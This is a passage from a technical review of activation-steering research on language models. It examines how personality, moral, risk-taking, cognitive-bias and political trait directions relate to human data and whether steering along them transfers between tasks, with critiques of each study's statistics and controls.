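The cosines correlate with the human values at 0.99. Swapping the labels of the satisfaction and loneliness directions moves the cosines to the pairs shown in the last column and lowers the correlation to 0. Three labels can be arranged in six ways, which give correlations of 0.99, 0.87, 0, −0.37, −0.62 and −0.87. Only the true arrangement reaches 0.99, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the smallest possible with three traits. Sixteen traits have about 21 trillion arrangements, from which Hsu and colleagues drew 10,000 at random.

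The cosines are smaller than most of the human correlations, but the two sets of values still match almost perfectly because a correlation does not depend on the overall size of the values.

The Mantel test has a known weakness when the things it compares fall into groups. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated quantities that each varied smoothly across a map. The test should have given false positives in 5 per cent of cases, but it gave them in 25 to 40 per cent with 50 sites and in up to 55 per cent with 200. The test shuffles the sites, which destroys the smoothness, so the shuffled data are a poor guide to what two smooth but unrelated quantities would produce.

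Subscales from the same questionnaire share a response format and a style of wording, which could raise both their correlations in people and their cosines in the model. Only 18 of the 120 pairs come from the same questionnaire, but the questionnaire groupings are visible in both the human correlations and the cosines for Qwen 14B. Repeating the comparison with only the other 102 pairs would show how much the same-questionnaire pairs affect the result. Hsu and colleagues removed the effect of similar item wording, as measured by text embeddings, and no model's result fell by as much as 0.03.

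### Which models have the human arrangement

The cosines matched the human correlations clearly only in the three largest instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Match between cosines and human correlations | Slope of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.37 | 1.35 |
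| Qwen 14B, base | 0.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama 8B, base | −0.06 | 1.00 |

No base model exceeded 0.14. The highest figures are somewhat inflated, because Hsu and colleagues chose the layer for each model by how well its cosines matched. At a fixed depth of about 60 per cent, the match fell from 0.66 to 0.51 in Qwen 14B and from 0.42 to 0.29 in Qwen 7B, and stayed at 0.37 in Llama 8B.

A model may have the human arrangement of traits and still show a low correlation. The directions in the small models were not very reliable, which lowers any correlation. In base models, the method may be the problem, because it relies on the model writing a long free answer in character, and base models have not been trained to follow such instructions. Directions taken from the moment before the model answers a questionnaire item might give a different result.

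Across all 14 models, those whose directions matched the human trait correlations more closely also had a steeper slope in their answers (r = 0.68, p = 0.008). This relationship was strong among the seven instruction-tuned models (r = 0.90) and weak among the seven base models (r = 0.17), but the difference between the groups was not significant. Models from the same family are also not independent. In the base Qwen 14B, the answers exaggerated the human correlations even though the directions hardly matched them.

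### Why probes exaggerate correlations

In nine of the models, Hsu and colleagues also fitted ridge probes to the activations just before each answer, to predict the student's actual answer. The correlations between the probes' predictions had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77, compared with 0.52 to 1.53 for the models' own answers. The gap was largest in the smallest Qwen, where the slopes were 1.47 and 0.52. This might suggest that even small models contain an exaggerated version of the human pattern that doesn't appear in their answers.

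A ridge probe can produce this exaggeration by itself. Suppose two traits correlate at 0.4 and the activations contain a noisy trace of each, with noise as large as the trait. The two traces correlate at 0.2. But because the traits are related, the best prediction of each trait uses both traces, and the two predictions correlate at 0.57.

Hsu and colleagues confirmed the problem with a synthetic control. They generated scores for 272 artificial people from the human correlations, mixed the scores into random activations, added noise and ran the same kind of probe. A perfect method would give a slope of 1. The slopes were 1.03 to 1.11 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, and 1.39 to 1.56 at a ratio of 0.1, which covers much of the range of slopes in the real models. The pattern of high and low correlations still matched the original almost perfectly, with agreement of 0.97 or above, so the probes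 distorted only the size of the correlations.

Subtracting an estimate of this inflation left values between −0.09 and 0.66 for the nine models. These values still correlated at 0.88 with the slopes of the models' answers. However, the noise estimates came from a different measurement, the reliability of the contrastive directions. The resulting deduction was smallest for Qwen 14B and largest for Qwen 3B, which could itself help produce the correlation.

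The probes also learned from the students' real answers, so even if the activations held only a copy of the questionnaire in the prompt, a probe could learn from other students that lonely people tend to be dissatisfied. Fitting the same probes directly to the answers in the prompt, without a language model, would show how much the activations add. The models answered in whole numbers, and rounding the probes' predictions in the same way cut their average slope from 1.60 to 0.71, below the average of 1.01 for the models' answers. The probes therefore show that information about the students is decodable, but they are a poor measure of how strongly a model links one trait to another.

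### The steering runs

The steering runs come closest to testing whether the directions affect the answers. Hsu and colleagues added each direction to the residual stream just before a questionnaire answer and measured how the probability-weighted average answer changed with steering strength. This gave a table of each direction's effect on each subscale. Some directions raise nearly all answers, and scores on some subscales change under almost any steering, so the researchers removed the row and column averages. They then compared what remained with the human correlations, again using the Mantel test.

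In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, the match was 0.28 (p = 0.009) with directions from ridge regression on the students' data and 0.14 (p = 0.216) with the contrastive directions used earlier to compute the cosines. The contrastive comparison included only the nine subscales with sufficiently reliable directions. That left 36 pairs instead of 120, so an effect as large as 0.28 could easily have gone undetected.

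The regression directions came from activations recorded while the model was about to answer questionnaires, the same kind of task as the one steered. The contrastive directions came from open answers about weekends and friendships, so only their use on a questionnaire tests whether steering transfers between different kinds of task. That test has so far shown no clear effect in the human pattern.

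Results elsewhere were uneven. The strongest specific effects appeared in the 3B Llama and Qwen models, although Qwen 3B's cosines were almost unrelated to the human correlations. Another run with Llama 8B gave a weaker result. Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory and say that decodability and geometry do not show that these directions produce the models' answers.

### What similar geometry predicts about transfer

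In the two-dimensional example at the start, the effect of a borrowed direction was proportional to its cosine with the target's readout. If each trait's direction were also its readout, the cosine between two traits' directions would determine how much steering one trait changes the other. For example, if the loneliness and satisfaction directions had a cosine of −0.3, steering along the loneliness direction would lower satisfaction by 30 per cent of the amount that equally strong steering along the satisfaction direction would raise it. If the directions were related as the traits are in people, steering a trait would have the largest side effects on the traits most strongly correlated with it in people.

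One experiment fits this prediction. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, a trait whose direction is positively related to that of nervousness. The increase in carelessness was 18 per cent of the increase in nervousness.

The cosine between two trait directions can be a poor predictor of how much steering one trait changes the other. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered two eight-billion-parameter models along Big Five directions, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. In Llama-3-8B, steering openness up rather than down raised the openness rating by 3.1 points and lowered the neuroticism rating by 3.5. After they adjusted the five directions so that every cosine between them was zero, steering openness still raised its rating by 2.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, and the text became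 less fluent.

Steering one trait can change another even when the cosine between their steering directions is zero, because the direction that steers a trait can differ from its readout, the direction along which the trait is measured. Suppose the steering directions for openness and neuroticism are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the readout for neuroticism is (−0.6, 0.8). A push of 1 towards openness then lowers neuroticism by 0.6. GPT-4o-mini, the rater, may also have contributed to the side effects if it tends to rate cheerful answers as both more open and less neurotic.

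The cosines also depend on the method used to find the directions. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) found nearly orthogonal Big Five directions in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, using regression on profiles of 406 fictional characters. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports clear overlaps, for instance between agreeableness and openness. The models and data differ, but the method alone could produce such a contrast. If a model encodes two traits along directions 60 degrees apart, exact noise-free probes are 120 degrees apart, because each probe must be orthogonal to the other trait's direction. A method that recovers the encoding directions would therefore give a cosine of 0.5, while probing the same model would give −0.5.

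Comparing the cosines with the measured side effects of the same directions, pair by pair, would test the prediction more directly. Hsu and colleagues compared both with the human correlations but not with each other. If the cosines predicted the side effects, they would be useful for steering whether or not they matched the human correlations.

Trait directions could relate to each other exactly as human traits do and still not transfer to another task. Suppose two traits have the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) when the model writes freely, and (0, 1) and (−0.87, 0.5) when it fills in a questionnaire. The cosine between the two directions is 0.5 in both tasks, so both pairs would match the human data equally well. But the first trait's free-writing direction is at right angles to its questionnaire direction, so adding the free-writing direction while the model fills in the questionnaire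 would have no effect on that trait.

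## Whether steering carries across questionnaires, choices and cognitive biases

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction may change its answers, so a change on the target task does not by itself show that a trait direction has transferred. None of the political steering experiments described earlier used random directions to rule this out. Three later studies of moral values, risk-taking and cognitive bias applied directions from one test to another, and two of them compared the effects with those of random directions.

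### Random and orthogonal directions as controls

To make a random direction, researchers draw each coordinate from a normal distribution and scale the result to length 1. They add it at the same layer and strength as the learned direction. A single random direction might have an unusually large or small effect by chance, so they draw many and check whether the learned direction's effect falls outside the range of the random directions' effects.

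Some researchers also use directions that are orthogonal (at right angles) to the learned one. This adds little in practice, because random directions are already almost orthogonal to it. In a space with n dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with any given direction, which is about 0.01 in the 8,192 dimensions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Another check is to reverse the push. If a direction carries the trait, reversing the push reverses its effect, whereas general disruption to the model may have the same effect either way. Suppose disruption lowers a bias score by 0.11 and the direction itself changes it by 0.02. A push away from bias then lowers the score by 0.13, and a push towards bias still lowers it by 0.09. Testing only the first push would show a reduction of 0.13. The direction's real effect is half the difference between the two results,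 or 0.02.

### From moral vignettes to a moral questionnaire

Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each foundation in 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 one-sentence vignettes per foundation, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote most of the vignettes in the style of an existing set, and experts checked them. Each direction was the difference between a model's mean representation of one foundation's vignettes and its mean representation of vignettes about breaches of ordinary social norms.

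The first target was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, on which respondents rate statements from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues scored each item as the average rating, weighted by the model's probabilities for the five options. They added or subtracted a direction at one layer, at strengths of up to 20 per cent of the average length of the activations there. A direction passed if the score for its foundation rose almost linearly with strength (R² of at least 0.90), which happened in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering did little general damage, as accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

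The 68 passes out of 70 are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise on the questionnaire. If a random direction had an even chance of raising the score at any layer, and the layers amounted to only five independent tries, at least one try would show a rise 97 per cent of the time, which is the same as the observed pass rate. Requiring the rise to follow a straight line might not exclude many of these, since small pushes often have nearly linear effects. The study doesn't report steering with random directions, which could have shown how often they pass.

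The pass mark also does not account for changes in the other four foundations, so a direction that only made high ratings more likely could meet it for all five. The study of sixteen psychological subscales removed general shifts of this kind before looking for a pattern, which may partly explain why its steering results were so much weaker.

The same directions were poor at detecting moral content in ordinary text. When Yu and colleagues projected Reddit posts onto them, the projections in the typical base model separated posts about a moral foundation from non-moral posts with an AUC of only 0.56 for loyalty and 0.61 for authority, even at the best layer. Several political directions showed the opposite pattern, predicting ideology well but steering unreliably.

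### From moral concerns to values and politics

In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues took a new direction, pointing from the authority vignettes to the care vignettes. They chose these because, in American surveys, people who stress care and fairness tend to be liberal, and those who stress loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to be conservative. To avoid choosing the layer on the target, they chose it using the moral questionnaire and kept it for two other instruments: a 21-item questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and a single question about political views, with answers from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

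For each model and outcome they fitted a line through the scores at seven strengths:

y = β₀ + kρ + ε

Here y is the score, ρ is the steering strength as a fraction of the activations' average length, β₀ is the fitted score without steering, and ε is the error. The transfer slope k is the change in score per unit of ρ. For conformity in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, k was −1.205, so the strongest steering towards care (ρ = 0.2) lowered the score by about 0.24 points.

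| Outcome | Predicted change with a push towards care | Models with the predicted sign | Slope, Llama-3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) | Slope, Qwen2.5 7B (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | up | 11 of 14 | 0.354 | 0.912 |
| Benevolence | up | 11 of 14 | 0.367 | 0.982 |
| Self-transcendence | up | 10 of 14 | 0.361 | 0.947 |
| Tradition | down | 11 of 14 | −0.677 | −0.914 |
| Conformity | down | 10 of 14 | −1.205 | −1.085 |
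| Conservation | down | 11 of 14 | −0.515 | −1.048 |
| Political self-placement | down (more liberal) | 4 of 14 | 0.061 | −0.683 |

Over the six outcomes about values, 64 of 84 signs (76 per cent) were as predicted. But the six outcomes overlap heavily. Self-transcendence is the average of universalism and benevolence, and conservation includes tradition and conformity. The scoring also subtracts each model's average rating, so when some values rise, others have to fall. Counting each model once is therefore safer. Ten of the 14 models had most of the six signs as predicted, and coin tosses would give ten or more about 9 per cent of the time.

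The count also includes negligible changes as successes. In the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, the slope for benevolence was 0.001, a change of 0.0002 points at the strongest steering. All seven signs were wrong in the base Mistral model.

Conservation usually includes a third value, security, which is not among the seven outcomes. If the conservation score is a plain average of its three values, the published slopes imply that security rose in six of the 14 models, contrary to the theory.

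### How a single rating can hide an effect

The political question gave the weakest result. Steering towards care made only four models more liberal (the base versions of the three Qwen2.5 models and the instruction-tuned Mistral). Six models became more conservative, and four did not change measurably. The paper's main text nevertheless presents this result as support for the link between these moral concerns and conservatism.

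Yu and colleagues give two explanations. A single question is a noisy measure, and training on human feedback may have taught the instruction-tuned models not to reveal a political position. The training explanation fits the four models that did not move, all of which are instruction-tuned, but it can't account for the base models, four of which moved the wrong way. The score is calculated directly from the model's probabilities, so repeating the test would give the same result. Noise can therefore only mean that the result depends on how this question is worded, which testing several rewordings would show.

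The way the question is scored could also hide an effect, as the personas may have done in the voting task. If a model chooses "moderate" (option 4) with a probability of 99.9 per cent and option 3 otherwise, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds of option 3 lowers the average rating by only 0.006. If the model were equally likely to choose either option, the same steering would lower the average by 0.38. The average also stays the same if steering makes options 3 and 5 more likely by equal amounts. A longer questionnaire partly reduces the risk of missing an effect, because a model is unlikely to be almost certain of its answer to every item.

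Log-odds avoid much of this problem. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) scored questionnaire items by the logarithm of the ratio between the total probability of the high ratings and that of the low ones. By this measure, the push in the example has a large effect on both models, even though the first model would still give the moderate answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Log-odds are therefore better for finding out whether a direction affects an answer at all, while the average rating is better for judging whether the change matters in practice.

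Hidden effects could explain the four flat results on the political question but not the six with the wrong sign. Those six slopes were fairly small, from 0.06 to 0.19, while the slopes of the three base Qwen2.5 models were between −0.59 and −0.68. The transfer to politics may be real in the Qwen2.5 family and absent in most of the others.

### What a model says about risk and what it chooses

A questionnaire can show only whether steering changes how a model describes itself. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the same steering also changes what the model does. They studied risk-taking in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families.

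Two games from psychology measured the models' behaviour. In the Columbia Card Task, the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Most cards earn points, but a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money that is lost if the balloon bursts. In both games the model stated one number of cards or pumps in advance, and the score compared its probability of stating a number above half the maximum with its probability of stating a lower one. For self-report, the models rated how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things in the DOSPERT questionnaire, and filled in a general personality questionnaire with no mention of risk.

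The researchers built directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups by source. They added and subtracted each direction and took the difference between the two scores. For comparison, they did the same with eight random directions per model. The table gives each group's typical effect, measured in standard deviations of the random directions' effects.

| Source of the direction | Example | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
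|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | turn over as many cards as possible | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on personality |
| The model's own choices | rounds in which it chose many cards or few | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | someone who seeks thrills | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | someone outgoing and careless | 0.4 | 8.9 |

An effect counted as real if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect. That threshold matches the 1 per cent critical value of the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty of estimating a standard deviation from only eight directions.

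Directions from descriptions of people passed this threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests but in none of the 40 tests of choices. Directions from the model's own choices passed in all 16 tests of choices but had only weak, inconsistent effects on self-report. Steering at up to eight times the standard strength did not change the pattern. So a direction that makes one of these models describe itself as a risk-taker may not make it take more risks.

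The random pushes may differ in size from the learned ones, because the procedure scales each direction by how much activations vary along it. If activations vary five times as much along a learned direction as along a random one, the learned push is five times as long. This could account for some of the 42 standard deviations, but it cannot explain the overall pattern. Directions from the model's own choices strongly affected choices but hardly affected self-report, while directions from descriptions of people did the reverse.

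The most surprising failure was between the two games. A direction built from the model's own choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other, although both games involve deciding how far to go for a reward when going further risks losing it. The researchers built these directions by comparing rounds in which the model chose many cards with rounds in which it chose few, and the model presumably chose more when there were fewer loss cards or larger gains. The direction may therefore represent favourable odds in that game instead of a willingness to take risks. Comparing rounds with the same odds would help to separate the two, for example by using prompts that lead the model to choose differently on identical boards.

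The balloon game scores call for some caution because they describe bare-number answers, which the models would rarely give. The models assigned only about 4 per cent of their probability to such answers.

### Whether instructions carry a willingness to take risks

Only directions built from instructions changed both choices and self-report. They passed the threshold in 11 of 16 tests of choices and 24 of 32 tests of self-report. But an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible also mentions a large quantity, and a direction built from it might just make large numbers more likely.

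Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for superficial features, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed those components from the steering directions. The instruction directions then kept only 32 per cent of their effect on choices and no longer passed the threshold at any steering strength. The directions from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect.

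This probably overstates the role of wording, because taking more risk in these games means choosing a larger number. Removing everything related to quantity may also remove part of the genuine policy, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. A version of the card game that asked how many cards to leave face down would help, because the riskier answer would then be the smaller number. If the original direction still led to riskier play, the effect would be hard to attribute to a preference for large numbers.

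Directions that changed choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report, and removing what they shared left 92 to 102 per cent of their effects. The researchers could therefore combine one direction of each kind and control the two measures almost independently. When both directions pointed towards more risk or both towards less, choices and self-report moved together 91 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, the two measures moved in opposite directions 77 per cent of the time, so a steered model's self-report could become more cautious while its choices became riskier.

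Separate directions can depend on shared computation in later layers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the other groups' directions from the model's activations throughout the network, the effects on choices fell to 40–61 per cent. Low cosine similarity between steering directions therefore does not show that a model computes the two kinds of answer independently.

### When any push reduces bias

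In the moral and risk studies, the aim was to move a score up or down along a scale. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, instead tried to remove errors, which makes it much easier to mistake disruption for success. They steered Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B and studied four families of cognitive bias:

- judgment biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number
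- information-processing biases, such as preferring whichever of two answers comes first
- social biases, such as filling a gap in a story with a stereotype
- response biases, such as picking the first option in an opinion survey

Each family had two versions of a short piece of guidance. For response biases, one version suggests that options listed first may deserve closer attention, and the other that order is unrelated to quality. The direction was the difference of means between prompts with the two versions. Subtracting it while the model worked on the bias tests reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent at the best settings.

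The comparison with 100 random directions is much less encouraging. At a strength of 1.5, the share of biased answers changed as follows.

| Family | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

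On average, the learned directions lowered the score by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113, or 94 per cent as much. The random directions did slightly better in three of the eight comparisons. None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.19 to 0.94), and orthogonal directions gave similar results. Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that learned directions consistently did better, by 1.6 per cent overall, although the averages in the table differ by only 0.7 percentage points. With 50 test items per family, a small effect specific to the learned directions could have gone undetected.

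This result changes how the transfer test should be interpreted. Directions lowered the bias score by 0.14 on average when applied to their own family and by 0.13 when applied to another, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.61). They therefore kept 93 per cent of their effect across families, but random directions, which carry nothing learned about any bias, kept about as much in the other comparison. The main text presents the cross-family result as a sign that the directions capture something common to many biases. The appendix suggests that any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the scores, which the random directions support.

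Steering can lower these bias scores simply by disrupting the model, because a model that has stopped responding to the question may count as unbiased. In the information-processing test, the model chooses between two answers, labelled "System Star" and "System Square", which are shown in both orders. It counts as biased if it picks the first answer both times, so a model that always wrote "System Star" would pass. The judgment questions test whether an irrelevant number shifts the model's estimates, and a model that gave the same percentage every time would show no shift.

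There are signs that steering damages the model at higher strengths. In a preliminary test with ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100 to 6.7 per cent at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. The comparison with random directions used a strength of 1.5. The finding that Llama kept its general abilities comes from a strength of only 0.1, which lowered the bias score by just 5 to 9 per cent. Larger reductions required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0.

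Steering the opposite way at the same strength would be a simple test of the two explanations. If adding the direction made the models more biased and subtracting it made them less biased, the effect would be unlikely to come merely from disturbing the models.

### Distance and controls together

The table arranges the tests by how far the target lies from the source within each study.

| Source | Target | Random directions | Result |
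|---|---|---|---|
| Moral vignettes | questionnaire on the same concerns | none | 68 of 70 passed, with the layer chosen on the target |
| Moral vignettes | values questionnaire | none | most signs right in 10 of 14 models |
| Moral vignettes | political self-placement | none | right sign in 4 of 14 models |
| Descriptions of people | self-report | 8 per model | 31 of 40 passed |
| Choices in one game | choices in another game | 8 per model | 7 per cent of the effect kept |
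| Descriptions of people | choices in games | 8 per model | 0 of 40 passed |
| Guidance on one bias | other biases | 100, in a separate test | no clear advantage over random directions |

In the study by Yu and colleagues, steering becomes steadily less successful as the target task gets further from the source. The method also becomes stricter, so the decline may not mean that transfer weakens with distance. Yu and colleagues chose the layer on the target only for the moral questionnaire, and only the political test relied on a single item. A fair comparison of the three targets would fix the layer in advance for all of them and score every item by log-odds.

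The risk study also shows that it is hard to tell from the tasks themselves how similarly a model represents them. The two games look much more alike than a personality profile and a questionnaire about skydiving and gambling, yet the direction from one game barely worked in the other. The model may likewise represent voting on a candidate and rating a politician's statement more differently than their shared subject suggests.

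Steering did not transfer more strongly in the larger models. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 70B, the transfer slope was 0.165 for universalism and −0.173 for conformity, compared with 0.354 and −1.205 in the 8B version. Huang and colleagues used models of 70 billion parameters or more and found no clear specific effect.

The best-supported transfer in the table is from descriptions of people to self-report, since it outperformed random directions in most tests and was tested with both positive and negative steering. However, these two tasks are similar, as both involve describing a personality. The moral directions may transfer between less similar tasks, and testing this would not require new materials. Yu and colleagues could use the same search to find the best layer for random directions on the moral questionnaire, then apply those directions to the values questionnaire and count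 how many produce the predicted pattern.

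## Why a direction transfers only in part

At least five things can go wrong when researchers apply a direction learned on one task to another. The direction may predict the trait well but work poorly for steering. It may capture only part of a multidimensional trait, or include cues that happened to occur with the trait in the source data. The output on the target task may hardly respond to steering along any direction, or the direction may already have been unreliable on the source task. Each fault has a different remedy, and researchers cannot tell from a weak result on the target task alone which fault caused it.

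### Directions that predict well but steer poorly

Sadeghi and Becker measured which directions in their series, which runs from a probe to the difference of means, work best for prediction and which work best for steering. Each direction has the form (C + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), the earlier formula for ridge probes, so a larger λ brings it closer to the difference of means. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because variances differ so much between models (τ is about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B).

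Prediction worked best with λ between 0.3τ and 3τ, and steering with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table shows the steering effect of three directions at equal side effects, as a multiple of the effect of the difference of means.

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
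| Truthfulness, Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Probes that detected truthfulness well steered weakly because most of the push went in directions that had little effect. At λ = τ, the cosine between the probe and the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46 across the six cases. Pushing along the probe disturbed neutral text less, so Sadeghi and Becker could make the push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but the extra strength did not make up for the low cosine.

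When the sentiment probes and steering prompts used the same texts, the direction at λ = τ had only 22 to 54 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. Sentiment looks like an exception when the probes read up to 120 words of a review but the steering prompts contain only the first 24 words and a closing phrase.

A probe also depends on the background variation in the source task. In the example at the start, the class means differed by (1, 1), the variances were 1 and 4, and the best probe pointed along (1, 0.25). Suppose the target task has the same difference of means but variances of 4 and 1. The best probe there points along (0.25, 1), and its cosine with the source probe is 0.47. If the activations are normally distributed, the source probe's AUC falls from 0.79 on the source task to 0.67 on the target. The difference of means has an AUC of 0.74 on both. So a probe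 can lose accuracy on a new task even when the trait lies along the same direction.

This explanation fits a contrast between earlier results. The political directions found by Kim and colleagues and by Zhang came from ridge probes, and they predicted well but steered unevenly. The moral directions found by Yu and colleagues were differences of means, and they showed the opposite pattern.

A probe's tilt can't explain everything, however. It should weaken the steering effect on both essays and votes, but the same kind of probe had a clear effect on Llama-2's essays but not on its votes. The moral directions also mostly failed to shift political self-placement as predicted, although they were computed as differences of means rather than by training probes.

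Researchers could isolate the effect of the method by computing a probe direction and a difference-of-means direction from the same prompts about politicians. They could then steer the model with each direction on the judging, voting and rewriting tasks, at strengths that cause equal side effects. If the difference-of-means direction worked where the probe direction failed, the failure would be due to the choice of method.

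Testing whether a direction transfers requires steering with it, because cosines can mislead. Sadeghi and Becker found a direction in Qwen for questions the model can't answer, and translated it into Gemma's activations. The translated direction had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own difference of means, so in the two-dimensional example it would have had the reverse effect. But steering Gemma with it raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 7 percentage points on questions where Gemma's wrong answers had been unstable, compared with 18 points for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random one. Gemma's difference of means apparently has a large component that is useful for neither prediction nor steering, and this distorts any cosine with it.

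### Traits with several dimensions

Republicans and Democrats in Congress differ on both economic and social issues, so a direction learned from their voting scores probably blends the two. Suppose activations have an economic and a social coordinate, with positive values for conservative positions, and the blended direction is (0.8, 0.6). Moving the activations one unit along this direction shifts answers about taxes, which depend only on the economic coordinate, by 0.8, and answers about abortion, which depend only on the social coordinate, by 0.6. Legalising drugs appeals to many free-market conservatives and repels many social conservatives, so answers about it might weight the two coordinates by (0.71, −0.71) and shift by only 0.14. The direction summarises conservatism in Congress fairly well, but its effect on an answer depends on which part of conservatism the question involves.

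*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) split the left–right axis into four dimensions and looked for directions in eight open models. In Llama 3 8B, activations for the pro-market position, which is right-wing on economics, were mixed with those for the pro-liberty position, which is left-wing on civil issues. Separate directions for the dimensions predicted positions in new data and could steer the models' statements.

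In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers prompted models with left-libertarian personas and had them take the Political Compass Test. All the models moved towards the libertarian end of the social axis, but Qwen2.5-7B also moved 2.83 points to the right on the economic axis, perhaps because the word "libertarian" led it to favour free markets. Prompting with a persona differs from steering along a direction, but this result also suggests that a single left–right scale is too simple.

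The number of political dimensions remains uncertain. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, ran a factor analysis on models' answers to questions about liberal and conservative views. One dominant dimension accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance, and they took this as support for treating the answers as mainly one-dimensional. The other 60 per cent could come from noise or further political dimensions.

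Some researchers represent a concept by a subspace, all combinations of several directions, rather than by a single direction. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) examined ten-dimensional subspaces for sentiment. In Gemma models, a subspace learned from both positive and negative texts contained at least 95 per cent of the difference of means, while one learned from only one kind contained about 10 per cent. The larger subspace also keeps stylistic and contextual dimensions that a single vector loses. Some of these might be useful parts of the concept and others irrelevant cues, so adding dimensions does not necessarily improve transfer. *MAxBench* (2026) adds a score for whether steering covers the full range of a concept, which could help identify a direction that affects only part of it.

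One way to test this explanation is to adapt the method of a study of robot-control models. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) identified the subspace associated with failure on each task, then reduced activations in that subspace while the model worked on a different task. Steering helped more when the two tasks' failure subspaces overlapped more, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.49 on two sets of tasks. Overlap between the success subspaces did not predict the gain.

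A political version could find k directions for each task, at right angles to each other and of length 1. With u₁ to uₖ for the source and v₁ to vₖ for the target,

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

The overlap is 1 when the two subspaces are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. If missing dimensions cause partial transfer, this overlap should predict the steering effect across many pairs of tasks better than the cosine between two single directions does. The source task's economic direction should also move economic answers on the target task nearly as well as the target's own economic direction, and the same should hold for the social direction and social answers.

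### Cues that accompany the trait

A difference-of-means direction includes every feature whose average differs between the two classes. If the conservative texts in the source data are one unit more conservative than the liberal ones and half a unit more formal, the direction is (1, 0.5), where the first coordinate is conservatism and the second is formality. On a target task where formality has no influence, adding this direction with a coefficient of 1 has an effect of 1. If formality counts against the intended answer as strongly as conservatism counts toward it, the effect is 0.5.

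The best evidence for such bundles comes from training rather than steering. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 questions and answers about a narrow subject. One set gave right-leaning answers about economics. Another discussed music in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who likes country. They compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans on 1,506 survey questions. The music training moved the model further towards Republicans than the economics training did. GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats by 0.047 before fine-tuning and by 0.008 after the economics training. After the music training, it was closer to Republicans by 0.058.

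The effect even extended to physical directions. After training models on right-leaning or left-leaning economics, Graham and colleagues asked them 160 questions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, 50 times each. The ranges below cover three versions of each training set.

| Share choosing | Before training | After right-leaning training | After left-leaning training |
|---|---|---|---|
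| Right over left | 0.445 | 0.471–0.490 | 0.361–0.375 |
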